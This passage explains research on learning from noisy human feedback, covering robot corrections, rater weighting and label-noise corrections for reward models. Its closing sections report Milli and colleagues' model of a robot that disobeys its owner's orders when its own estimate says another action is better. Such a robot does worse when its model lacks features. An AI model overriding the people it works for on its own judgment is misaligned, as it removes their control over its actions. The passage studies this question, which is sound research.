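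$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α is the size of the learning step. If a push raises the arm's distance from the book by 0.3 and its distance from the lamp by 0.1, the robot increases both weights, even if the owner doesn't care about the lamp.

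Their alternative, which Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2018, assumes that each push concerns one feature. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its path would have changed if only the weight on the book had been different, do the same for the lamp, and choose the feature that best matches the push. This is too slow to do while the arm is moving, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. It can still learn about a different feature at the next moment.

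They compared the two rules using a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but tended to pull it towards her own body as well. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it learned about every feature, and 3.56 when it learned about one at a time. The rules performed identically with a simulated person who pushed perfectly.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule ended with weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed, because this rule preserved the correct angle but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they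 didn't use less time or force to correct it. Unlike an ordinary owner, they knew which rule the robot was using and which features it could learn.

The one-at-a-time rule works only when the intended change is the largest one. If the owner means to push the arm away from the book, but their hand slips and the push changes the arm's distance from the lamp more, the robot learns only about the lamp.

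Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, keep all the features but also track how sure the robot is about each feature's weight. In their example, a robot carries coffee near a laptop that is close to a table. When a person pushes the robot away from the laptop, the cup also moves away from the table. A robot that stores only its best guess will avoid both from then on, while one that tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop and remain unsure about the table.

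They do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, with one fixed preference that each correction measures directly, the filter moves the estimate towards the latest correction by the fraction

$$K = \frac{P}{P+N}$$

where *P* is the variance of the current estimate and *N* the variance of the noise in a correction. If *P* starts at 1 and *N* is 4, the first correction moves the estimate a fifth of the way, the second a sixth and the third a seventh. A single clumsy push therefore has a limited effect, and the effect shrinks as the evidence grows. Losey and O'Malley also let the preference drift slightly between corrections, which stops the fraction from falling to zero.

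The researchers tested the filter on simulated people who corrected only the worst point of each path, a bias that violates the filter's assumption of random noise. Over 100 runs with 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting point, the filter learned the preferences faster than a learner that kept only a best guess, even though the researchers matched that learner's step size to the filter's average at each round. Choosing the arrangement that would most reduce the filter's uncertainty helped further, especially when the robot already knew about the laptop but not the table. The arrangement matters because pushes can't show which object the owner cares about if the laptop and table are always together. Placing them at opposite ends of the room ensures that a push can only be about one of them.

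Both methods treat each push separately, but people often make several related pushes, such as one to lower the cup and another to correct the tilt this caused. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues for interpreting such a series as a whole.

### Corrections that no candidate explains

Suppose the owner pushes the arm because it is too close to her face, and the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm, so the robot concludes that she wants things carried closer to the table. Assigning a probability to each candidate explanation doesn't prevent this mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. If one candidate gives the push a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.00001, the push multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 100, even though both are terrible explanations.

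Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use the effort behind a push to detect this. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. If she has pushed mostly sideways, she could have lowered it just as much with far less force, so she probably had something else in mind. For each feature, the robot works out the gentlest push that would have produced the same change, and calculates

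$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*}\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here *u* is the actual push, *u*\* the gentlest one, and *k* the number of dimensions in which she can push. This β works in the opposite direction to the one in the earlier noisy-choice formula, so a high value means an efficient push. Suppose she can push in two dimensions and only the downward part affects the height. A push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives a β of 25. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives about 0.11, so the robot should doubt that the push was about the table.

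The robot converts the score into a probability that the push was relevant, meaning it concerned a feature the robot knows about. It then multiplies its usual learning step by that probability, so it learns less from pushes that are less likely to be relevant.

To calibrate the scores, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup, and told them which feature to correct. They then recalculated each score as though the robot knew about only some of the features. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot knew about scored significantly higher than the rest. The other pushes still changed the features it knew about, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

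In a second experiment, also with 12 participants, people corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and in half of the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. On those tasks, the cautious robot's motion was significantly closer to the ideal (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, caution made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot.

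A push can also score low because the person is clumsy. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a longer treatment of the same idea, illustrates the difference with three demonstrations. The robot's model included the efficiency of the path, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. The robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, and the same weights with less confidence from a real person's imperfect demonstration. The third demonstration perfectly showed the cup being kept away from the person's body, but the model had no feature for that distance, so the robot's belief stayed spread almost evenly over all the possible weights. Distinguishing the two causes this way required a full calculation over weights and confidence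 together, which is generally too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push as it happens.

The cautious robot avoids learning something false, but it also doesn't learn what its owner wanted, so she will have to keep pushing the arm away from her face. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and say a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model. Repeated forceful pushes that the robot can't explain would be a good reason for it to stop and ask.

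### Allowing for reactions to something else

The same idea works for frowns, which have no measurable effort behind them. Let ε be the chance that a signal has nothing to do with the event in question. The signal is then about the event with probability 1 − ε and about something else with probability ε, and its overall likelihood is a mixture of the two cases:

$$P(\text{signal}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{signal} \mid \text{event}) + \varepsilon\,P(\text{signal} \mid \text{anything else})$$

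The first probability on the right depends on what the owner wants, but the second doesn't, because her reaction to a phone message is unrelated to how she feels about books.

Suppose that when she reacts to the shelving of a book, her reaction is a frown 60% of the time if she minds and 10% of the time if she doesn't. If every reaction concerns the book, one frown multiplies the odds that she minds by 6. Now suppose that half of her reactions concern something else, and that 20% of those are frowns. The multiplier becomes

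$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.40}{0.15} \approx 2.7$$

Starting from 50%, the first robot becomes 86% sure that she minds and the second 73%.

The difference is greater for signals that look conclusive. Suppose she would never frown at the shelving of a book unless she minded. A robot that attributes every frown to the book would be certain after one. In the mixture, the bottom of the fraction can't fall below 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance of a frown about something else, so the multiplier can't exceed 0.40/0.10 = 4. From even odds, a single frown can make the robot at most 80% sure that she minds. If the frown was really about her phone, a few ordinary reactions can correct the robot's mistake.

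In general, if she frowns with probability *p* when she minds and the reaction is about the event, and with probability *q* when it is about something else, the cap is

$$1 + \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{\varepsilon\,q}$$

The cap is therefore high for signals that rarely have another cause. She frowns at many things, but if only 1% of her unrelated reactions were shouts, and she shouted about her books as readily as she frowns about them, one shout could multiply the odds by up to 61. A remark that names the book has almost no other possible cause, so the mixture hardly limits how much it can change the odds.

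When every reaction concerns the book, the robot needs about 4 reactions on average to become 95% sure that she minds. When half of them concern something else, it needs about 16. Most of this slowdown comes from the unrelated reactions themselves, and the robot can't avoid it by treating every reaction as if it were about the book. If it kept multiplying by 6 after each frown, it would be too confident, and it would reach the wrong answer if a large enough share of the reactions were unrelated. Suppose three quarters of her reactions concern something else. Even if she minds, she then frowns in only 30% of her reactions, because most of the unrelated ones are smiles or shrugs. A robot that expects 60% would gradually become convinced that she doesn't mind. With the correct ε, it would still reach the right answer, after about 60 reactions.

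A small allowance for irrelevant signals loses little information when most signals are relevant. With ε = 0.1, an ordinary frown still multiplies the odds by 5.1 instead of 6, and the most extreme frown multiplies them by 28 instead of infinity.

The robot can also use timing to set ε separately for each reaction. This allows for the possibility that none of the robot's actions caused the reaction, which TAMER does not. Suppose that half of the owner's reactions in the ten seconds after the robot shelves a book are about the book and follow the gamma distribution above, while the other half are unrelated and are spread evenly over that time. A reaction after half a second then has about a 9% chance of being unrelated, and a frown multiplies the odds by 5.2. After two seconds, the chance is about 83%, and a frown multiplies the odds by 1.5.

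The cap applies to each frown separately, so two frowns can multiply the odds by up to 16 and five by more than 1,000. This is reasonable if the frowns have independent causes. But if her phone buzzes every evening just as the robot shelves her book, the frowns share a cause, and the same misattribution compounds night after night despite the cap. A later section discusses this problem.

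## Learning how far to trust each signal and each person

In the calculations so far, the robot knows how consistent its owner's reactions are. A real robot has to estimate this, and it will make confident mistakes if its estimate is too high but mostly waste time if it is too low. Suppose the robot wants to be 95% sure before it changes its habits, and assumes *C* = 0.9 when the true value is 0.6. It stops at a lead of two frowns and is 99% sure that she minds, when the evidence supports only 69%. If it assumes 0.6 when the true value is 0.9, it waits for a lead of eight, which takes about 10 signals instead of 2 or 3.

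With a single source and no prior leaning, a wrong estimate of the source's reliability changes how sure the robot is but not which answer it considers most likely. When several people disagree, a wrong estimate of their reliability can change the answer too.

### Weighting people by their reliability

Suppose a developer asks four raters which of two chatbot answers is more accurate. One rater is right 90% of the time and picks answer A. The other three are each right 60% of the time and pick answer B. Under the log-odds rule, each person's vote counts for

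$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where *p* is the probability that the person is right. The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20. The other three have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so the rule favours A, with a probability of 73%. It would take six raters at 60% to outvote the one at 90%. Over many such questions, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority, with a coin toss to settle ties, is right only 76% of the time.

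No other way of combining the votes does better if the raters err independently, each rater is as reliable when A is correct as when B is, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A rater who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The weights are very sensitive to small errors in estimated accuracy when that accuracy is close to 100%. A rater at 99% has a weight of 4.6, more than twice that of a rater at 90%. A rater who answered all ten test questions correctly would get an infinite weight if the developer treated her score as her true accuracy. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to every rater's record, which makes her score 11 out of 12 and her weight 2.4.

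### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Test questions need known answers, which rarely exist when the question is what somebody wants. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works without known answers. It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, usually the majority's. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing her answers with that guess, and uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is. Raters with fewer apparent errors now count for more, so some of the answers change, and so do the error rates estimated from them. The method repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

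Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can identify a rater who approves of nearly everything. Her rare disapproval is much stronger evidence than her approval.

Agreement can reveal reliability because reliable people agree with each other more often than unreliable people do. If two raters err independently and each is equally accurate on both answers, the probability *a* that they agree satisfies

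$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 66% of questions, Anna and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 54%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying Anna's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of questions Anna gets right. So she is right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 70% for Ben and 60% for Carla, without using any of the correct answers.

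The square also allows a second solution, in which Anna is right only 10% of the time and the other two are also wrong more often than right. The raters would agree exactly as often in that case, so any method of this kind has to assume that most people are right more often than not.

The method also has to assume that people's errors are independent. If Ben and Carla share a misconception that raises their agreement from 54% to 70%, the same arithmetic lowers Anna's estimated accuracy from 90% to 68% and raises Ben's from 70% to 95%. The method would then rate Ben the most accurate because he makes the same mistakes as Carla.

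### Crowd-PrefRL and minority views

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses agreement between users to train simulated robots from a crowd's preferences. Each user compares pairs of short clips of a robot moving. The Spectral Meta-Learner combines their answers into one label per pair of clips, and a reward model learns from these labels. To weight the users, the Spectral Meta-Learner calculates how strongly each pair of users' answers vary together, then takes one weight per user from the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. In the simple case above, the weights are proportional to 2*p* − 1, so a 90% rater counts four times as much as a 60% rater, compared with 5.4 times under the log-odds rule.

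The researchers simulated all the users with the noisy-choice model, added accidental slips, and chose settings that gave most users error rates between 15% and 40%. They generated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 users) for a walking task. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, and more accurate than the best single member in nearly all of them. The gain over majority votes was usually no more than four percentage points and was largest in crowds whose members differed most in reliability.

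The small gain still mattered in training. In a crowd of 15, weighting reduced label errors by about four points, and robots trained on the weighted labels did better on all three tasks than robots trained on majority votes. On two of the tasks, they did nearly as well as robots trained on perfect labels. Weighting made little difference to the robots' performance when it barely improved the labels.

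A person who wants something different from everyone else looks much like an unreliable one. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users watching a hopping robot, of whom 11 wanted it to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, a value near zero separated the two groups' weights. A method that applied such weights would ignore the minority or count its answers as evidence for the opposite. But a designer can also use the gap between the groups to detect the minority. In a larger crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a clustering algorithm identified two groups without being given the number of groups. Separate labels for each group then had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

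Later in training, the robot had learned to run and jump together. The same clips then satisfied both groups, so their answers no longer differed and the method could not distinguish them. The method detects conflicting wishes only when the examples make people choose between them. It also requires every user to label every pair, and nobody has yet tested it on real people.

### How much random error reward models tolerate

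Public preference datasets usually don't record who gave each label, as Chhan and colleagues note, so a developer often can't give more weight to the more reliable people. The simplest alternative is to train on the labels as they are and rely on the errors to cancel out.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how well this works in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They cite estimates that 20–40% of the labels in such datasets are wrong. In their experiments on summaries and dialogue, they treated a large reward model's judgements as correct and corrupted a chosen share of them. They then trained a smaller language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured success by how often the trained model's output beat that of the same model before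 training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase cost 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, and did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the inverse-square rule, under which going from 10% to 20% wrong labels raises the number needed by a factor of 1.8, while going from 40% to 45% raises it fourfold. (Image classifiers have learned from data with far more wrong labels than right ones, for reasons that a later section explains.)

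Newer experiments also show a slow decline followed by a collapse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced some or all of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.5. The model scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%. A random label still favors the right answer about half the time, so these percentages overstate the errors. Safety scores stayed above 0.74 until every label was random, while scores on difficult chat questions fell from 0.678 to 0.548 as the random share rose from 25% to 75%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend for clean labels still held, though slightly less tightly, when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The researchers suspect that the noise would need more samples to average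 out.

A reward model trained on noisy labels can still rank responses correctly, but with much lower confidence. If people prefer one response 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, only 74% of the labels favor that response. It still gets the higher score, but the difference in score, measured in log-odds, falls from 2.2 to 1.05.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) observed this effect in reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu randomly swapped labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. But swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point, so developers who check only accuracy would miss most of the change.

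The loss of score difference is partly harmless, since noisier data should make a model's predictions less confident. But Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and the benefit of doing so shrank as he swapped more labels. With half the labels swapped, the choice was no better than random, although the reward model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising with the number of options. His standard of comparison was a reward model trained on the original labels, which are themselves noisy. Fifty people he recruited agreed with a sample of those labels only 56% of the time.

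It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs whose responses were closest in quality, but reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. The two results are compatible because Wu reversed every close pair, which made the error systematic. In the noisy-choice model that Gao and colleagues used for one of their tests, the label on a close pair is nearly random but never more likely to be wrong than right.

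Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs with similar scores. This helped when errors were concentrated in those pairs, even when they discarded more than half the data, but not when errors were equally likely in all pairs. They used the true reward model to decide which pairs to discard, which developers filtering real chat feedback can't do.

Label errors have done more harm in robot-control experiments. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), raising the label error rate from 0 to 20% cut some established methods' performance by up to 73% on particular datasets. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compared clips of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and their labels contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. People may have been judging something that the programmed reward left out, but more of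 these labels would make a system worse at learning that reward.

### Correcting for flipped labels

If a developer knows how often labels are flipped, she can correct for it during training. A reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is large when its prediction disagrees with the label. Let ℓ(*y*) be the loss for label *y*, ℓ(−*y*) the loss for the opposite label, and ε the probability that a label has been flipped. (In the previous section ε meant the chance that a signal was about something else.) For any ε below one half, the corrected loss is

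$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the true label is *y*, the model sees *y* with probability 1 − ε and −*y* with probability ε. Its average corrected loss is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(y) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-y) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(y)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(y)$$

The terms in ℓ(−*y*) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the average equals the loss on clean data. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that response A is better, and A really is better. The loss is 0.22 if the label is A and 1.61 if it is B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. The label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected losses average 0.22.

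The corrected losses are further apart than the original ones, which makes each label a noisier guide. For a given pair, the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\big[\ell(y)-\ell(-y)\big]^2$$

As ε approaches one half, the numerator barely changes, so the variance grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². This is the inverse-square rule again, because 1 − 2ε equals 2*C* − 1 when *C* = 1 − ε. Correcting for the flips removes the bias but doesn't recover the information they destroyed.

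Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this correction to language models. They proved that, under certain conditions, their method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

They tested it on film reviews, where the model had to continue a review in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

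An older remedy, label smoothing, adds a small share of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but doesn't remove the bias, and with DPO it scored only 0.83. The test suited the corrected method, though, because the researchers flipped every label with the same probability, as the formula assumes, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

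A wrong estimate of the flip rate ε brings back some of the bias. If the developer sets ε too low, part of the opposite label's loss remains in the average. If she sets it too high, the correction subtracts too much and pushes the model towards overconfidence. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on data held back from training.

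Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, consider a precise estimate unrealistic. Their loss treats each label as a mixture of a correct judgement and a flip, much like the mixture used earlier for unrelated frowns. If Δ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

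This loss can't rise above −log *a*, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. With an ordinary loss, such labels have the most influence, though many of them are errors. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum if the developer overestimates the flip rate, so she can safely set it a little high. But they assume that one response in each pair is certainly better, which leaves out pairs on which people have different preferences.

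Errors can also enter when a finished reward model's scores guide the training of a language model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied answers that a reward model marks as right or wrong. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers falls to 70% of its true size. They proved that the language model then settles at a lower accuracy, however long it trains. This happens because training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker reward offsets less of that penalty. Estimating the two error rates and correcting for them raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

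### When some labels are noisier than others

Using a single flip rate means assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Nearly everyone will mark down an assistant that books a meeting for 2 pm when the user asked for 10 am, but raters will differ more over whether a distressed user needs practical advice or sympathy.

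*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimates the noise separately for each response. It uses ratings of single responses, such as likes, and gives each response two error rates: μ, the chance that a good response gets a negative label, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a positive label. Noisy labels alone usually aren't enough to estimate these rates. If 70% of similar responses get a like, people may truly like 70% of them, or they may like them all and mislabel 30%. So CleanRM also needs a few clean labels, which a developer might get from experts or from repeated ratings.

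The method first trains a small network to predict μ and ν for each response. It uses them to undo the noise in each label *r*, which is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a like becomes 1.29 and a dislike becomes −0.14. Neither value is a possible label, but for a truly good response they average exactly 1. The method then matches these recovered values to the clean labels by optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for a match is larger if the labels differ or the responses have little in common. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the total penalty.

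CleanRM then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that has two error rates. For a like, it is

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1)-\mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If μ and ν both equal ε, this becomes the earlier formula. Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is right on average as long as, for every response, the two rates are correct and add up to less than one. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the network has estimated the rates.

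The researchers tested CleanRM on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and added noise to the rest, with the noise varying between responses. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, performed best of the 20 other methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
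|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

When the researchers gave every response the same error rate, CleanRM lost 46% to 75% of its improvement over no correction, depending on the dataset. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Language models trained with its reward model were also safer. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 after training with CleanRM, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

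However, the researchers generated the noise themselves and treated the datasets' original labels as the truth. A developer would have to find clean labels, and asking people to review their earlier choices may not produce them. Wu showed raters a response they had just rejected, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. The raters missed 91% of these swaps. Asking them to judge again without reminding them of their first choice would be a better check, though they could make the same mistake twice.

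### Signals whose meaning nobody has defined

These corrections assume that somebody has already decided what each signal means. Suppose the owner sometimes hums and sometimes sighs after the robot puts something away, and nobody has told the robot which sound means approval. Interaction-grounded learning, which Tengyang Xie, John Langford and colleagues introduced in 2021, infers what a signal means while learning what to do.

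The original version makes two main assumptions. The first is that the signal depends only on whether the action was good, not on anything else about the situation or the action. The second is that random behaviour is usually bad. Suppose each object has ten possible places and only one is right. The owner hums after 70% of correct placements and 20% of wrong ones, and sighs after the rest. By placing objects at random, the robot can learn that one place for each object draws far more hums than the others. The hum could mean that this place is right, or that it is wrong and the other nine are right. Under the second assumption, most random placements are wrong, so the robot can conclude that the hum means approval.

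The method fails if something else about the action affects the signal. If the owner sighs at the whine of the motor whenever the robot reaches up to a high shelf, the robot will learn to avoid high shelves even for things that belong there.

People also use the same signal differently. One listener skips songs she dislikes, while another skips songs she likes but has heard too often. Jessica Maghakian, Paul Mineiro and colleagues extended the method to recommendations in 2022 by letting a signal's meaning vary from user to user. They still assume that, for a given user and level of satisfaction, the signal doesn't depend on which item she saw.

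Their system shows items at random and trains a model to guess from a user's signal which item she saw. If a skip makes one song a more likely guess than the others, her skips reveal something about how she feels about that song. To tell pleasure from displeasure, the system needs at least one clearly negative signal, such as a dislike button, and it assumes that users are indifferent to most items. On data from a working image recommender, the inferred reward did about as well as one that engineers had designed by hand, without anyone having to decide in advance how much a click was worth. But people may click on a shocking picture whether or not they are glad to have seen it, which would break the assumption that a picture affects clicks only through the user's satisfaction.

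## Following the latest order or the accumulated belief

Suppose the robot has seen four more signals for leaving its owner's open books alone than against. At *C* = 0.7, it is 97% sure that she wants them left alone. One evening she tells it to put a book away. If the robot treats the order as one more signal with *C* = 0.7, its belief that she wants the book left open falls only to 93%, and it doesn't move the book. If it assumes that her orders are right 99% of the time, the belief falls to about 23%, and it shelves the book. Most people don't expect a robot to weigh their orders against earlier signals. Milli and colleagues built a model to work out what an owner gains or loses when a robot does this.

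### Obedience and autonomy advantage

In their model, a person supervises a robot through a series of separate decisions. Each time, she orders one of the available actions, and the robot then carries out either that action or another. The robot's goal is to maximize her reward, but only she knows the reward function. As in the work on physical corrections, this function is a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to learn the weights, this time from her orders. Her orders follow the noisy-choice model, so some of them are mistakes.

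Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what she orders. They define autonomy advantage as the extra reward that the robot earns, on average, compared with following the order:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it repeats every mistake its owner makes. A robot must sometimes disobey to do better.

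### If the robot's model is right

The best possible robot in this model acts on the posterior mean, which is the average of the candidate weights, each counted according to its probability. Since the reward is a weighted sum, the action that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest expected reward. The robot has already used the latest order to update its belief, and it can always choose the ordered action, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. On average, it therefore does at least as well as a robot that obeys every order, though it can still be wrong on a particular evening.

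If the person is perfectly rational, this robot obeys her every time. Her order rules out all the weights under which another action would be better, so the ordered action is best under any that remain. If she makes mistakes, the robot's belief eventually becomes accurate enough for it to recognise mistaken orders and stop following them.

In the long run, the robot obeys a person's orders only when they are best for her. The noisier her orders are, the more she eventually gains from this, but the gain takes longer because noisy orders are poor evidence. The table shows this for a person who repeatedly faces the same two options, one better than the other by one unit of reward.

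| Noise β | Wrong orders | Eventual advantage per decision | Orders needed for 95% belief, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.45 | 150 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with harder choices. At each step, the simulated person ordered one of 10 actions, each with 10 features. The researchers randomly drew the features and the weight she gave each one, and set β to 2. At that value, the noisy-choice formula implies that she orders the best action only about half the time. The robot earned more than an obedient one would have, and its advantage eventually reached the highest possible value, while its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. With noisier people, the advantage grew more slowly but ended higher.

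### Obeying the first order

The simulated robot replaced the posterior mean with the maximum likelihood estimate, which takes less computation to find. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. It also converges on the right weights, and it has two advantages over the posterior mean.

The robot follows its owner's first order because, after a single order, the most likely weights are ones that make that order a good choice. A robot with a strong prior might refuse the same order. The designer has to cap the size of the weights, because larger weights always make the order look more probable.

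The maximum-likelihood robot refuses a first order only if no weights would make the ordered action the single best one. Suppose the robot knows two features, tidiness and quietness, and has three ways to clean a room, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Under any weights, either the first or the third option does at least as well as the middle one, so the middle one is never the single best. If the owner orders it, no robot that picks the best action under its estimated weights will obey. The maximum-likelihood robot is therefore at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot of this kind.

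The other advantage is that a wrong guess about β does not change the robot's choice. The noisy-choice formula depends only on the weights divided by β. If the robot assumes twice the true β, it estimates weights twice as large, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because β determines how quickly her orders outweigh its prior. This advantage holds only for errors in the amount of noise, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

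### Missing features and the first-order check

Orders, like pushes, may concern a feature that the robot's model leaves out. If the owner wants the book shelved because a visitor's puppy chews paper, a robot whose model has no feature for puppies can only interpret the order as a mistake.

In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often. Their advantage could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, because the extra features allow more possible explanations for an order. They still gained an advantage, which eventually reached the maximum because their candidate reward functions included the true one, which gives the irrelevant features zero weight. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features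 rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, and for each one it works out whether it would have followed that order had it received no others. With the right features, it almost always should have, unless the person often gives orders that no weights could justify. If the share of orders it would have followed is clearly below 100%, the robot concludes that its model lacks something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. With a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they did without the check, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run.

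The check works because few orders can be the best choice under a model with few features. If there are ten actions and the robot's model has only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so orders to take the other eight would look like mistakes. But with nine or more features, an order to take almost any of the ten actions is the best choice under some weights, even if the features are the wrong ones. The check can therefore show that a model is too small, but not that a large model leaves out what matters. Adding extra features, as the researchers advise, makes the check less informative.

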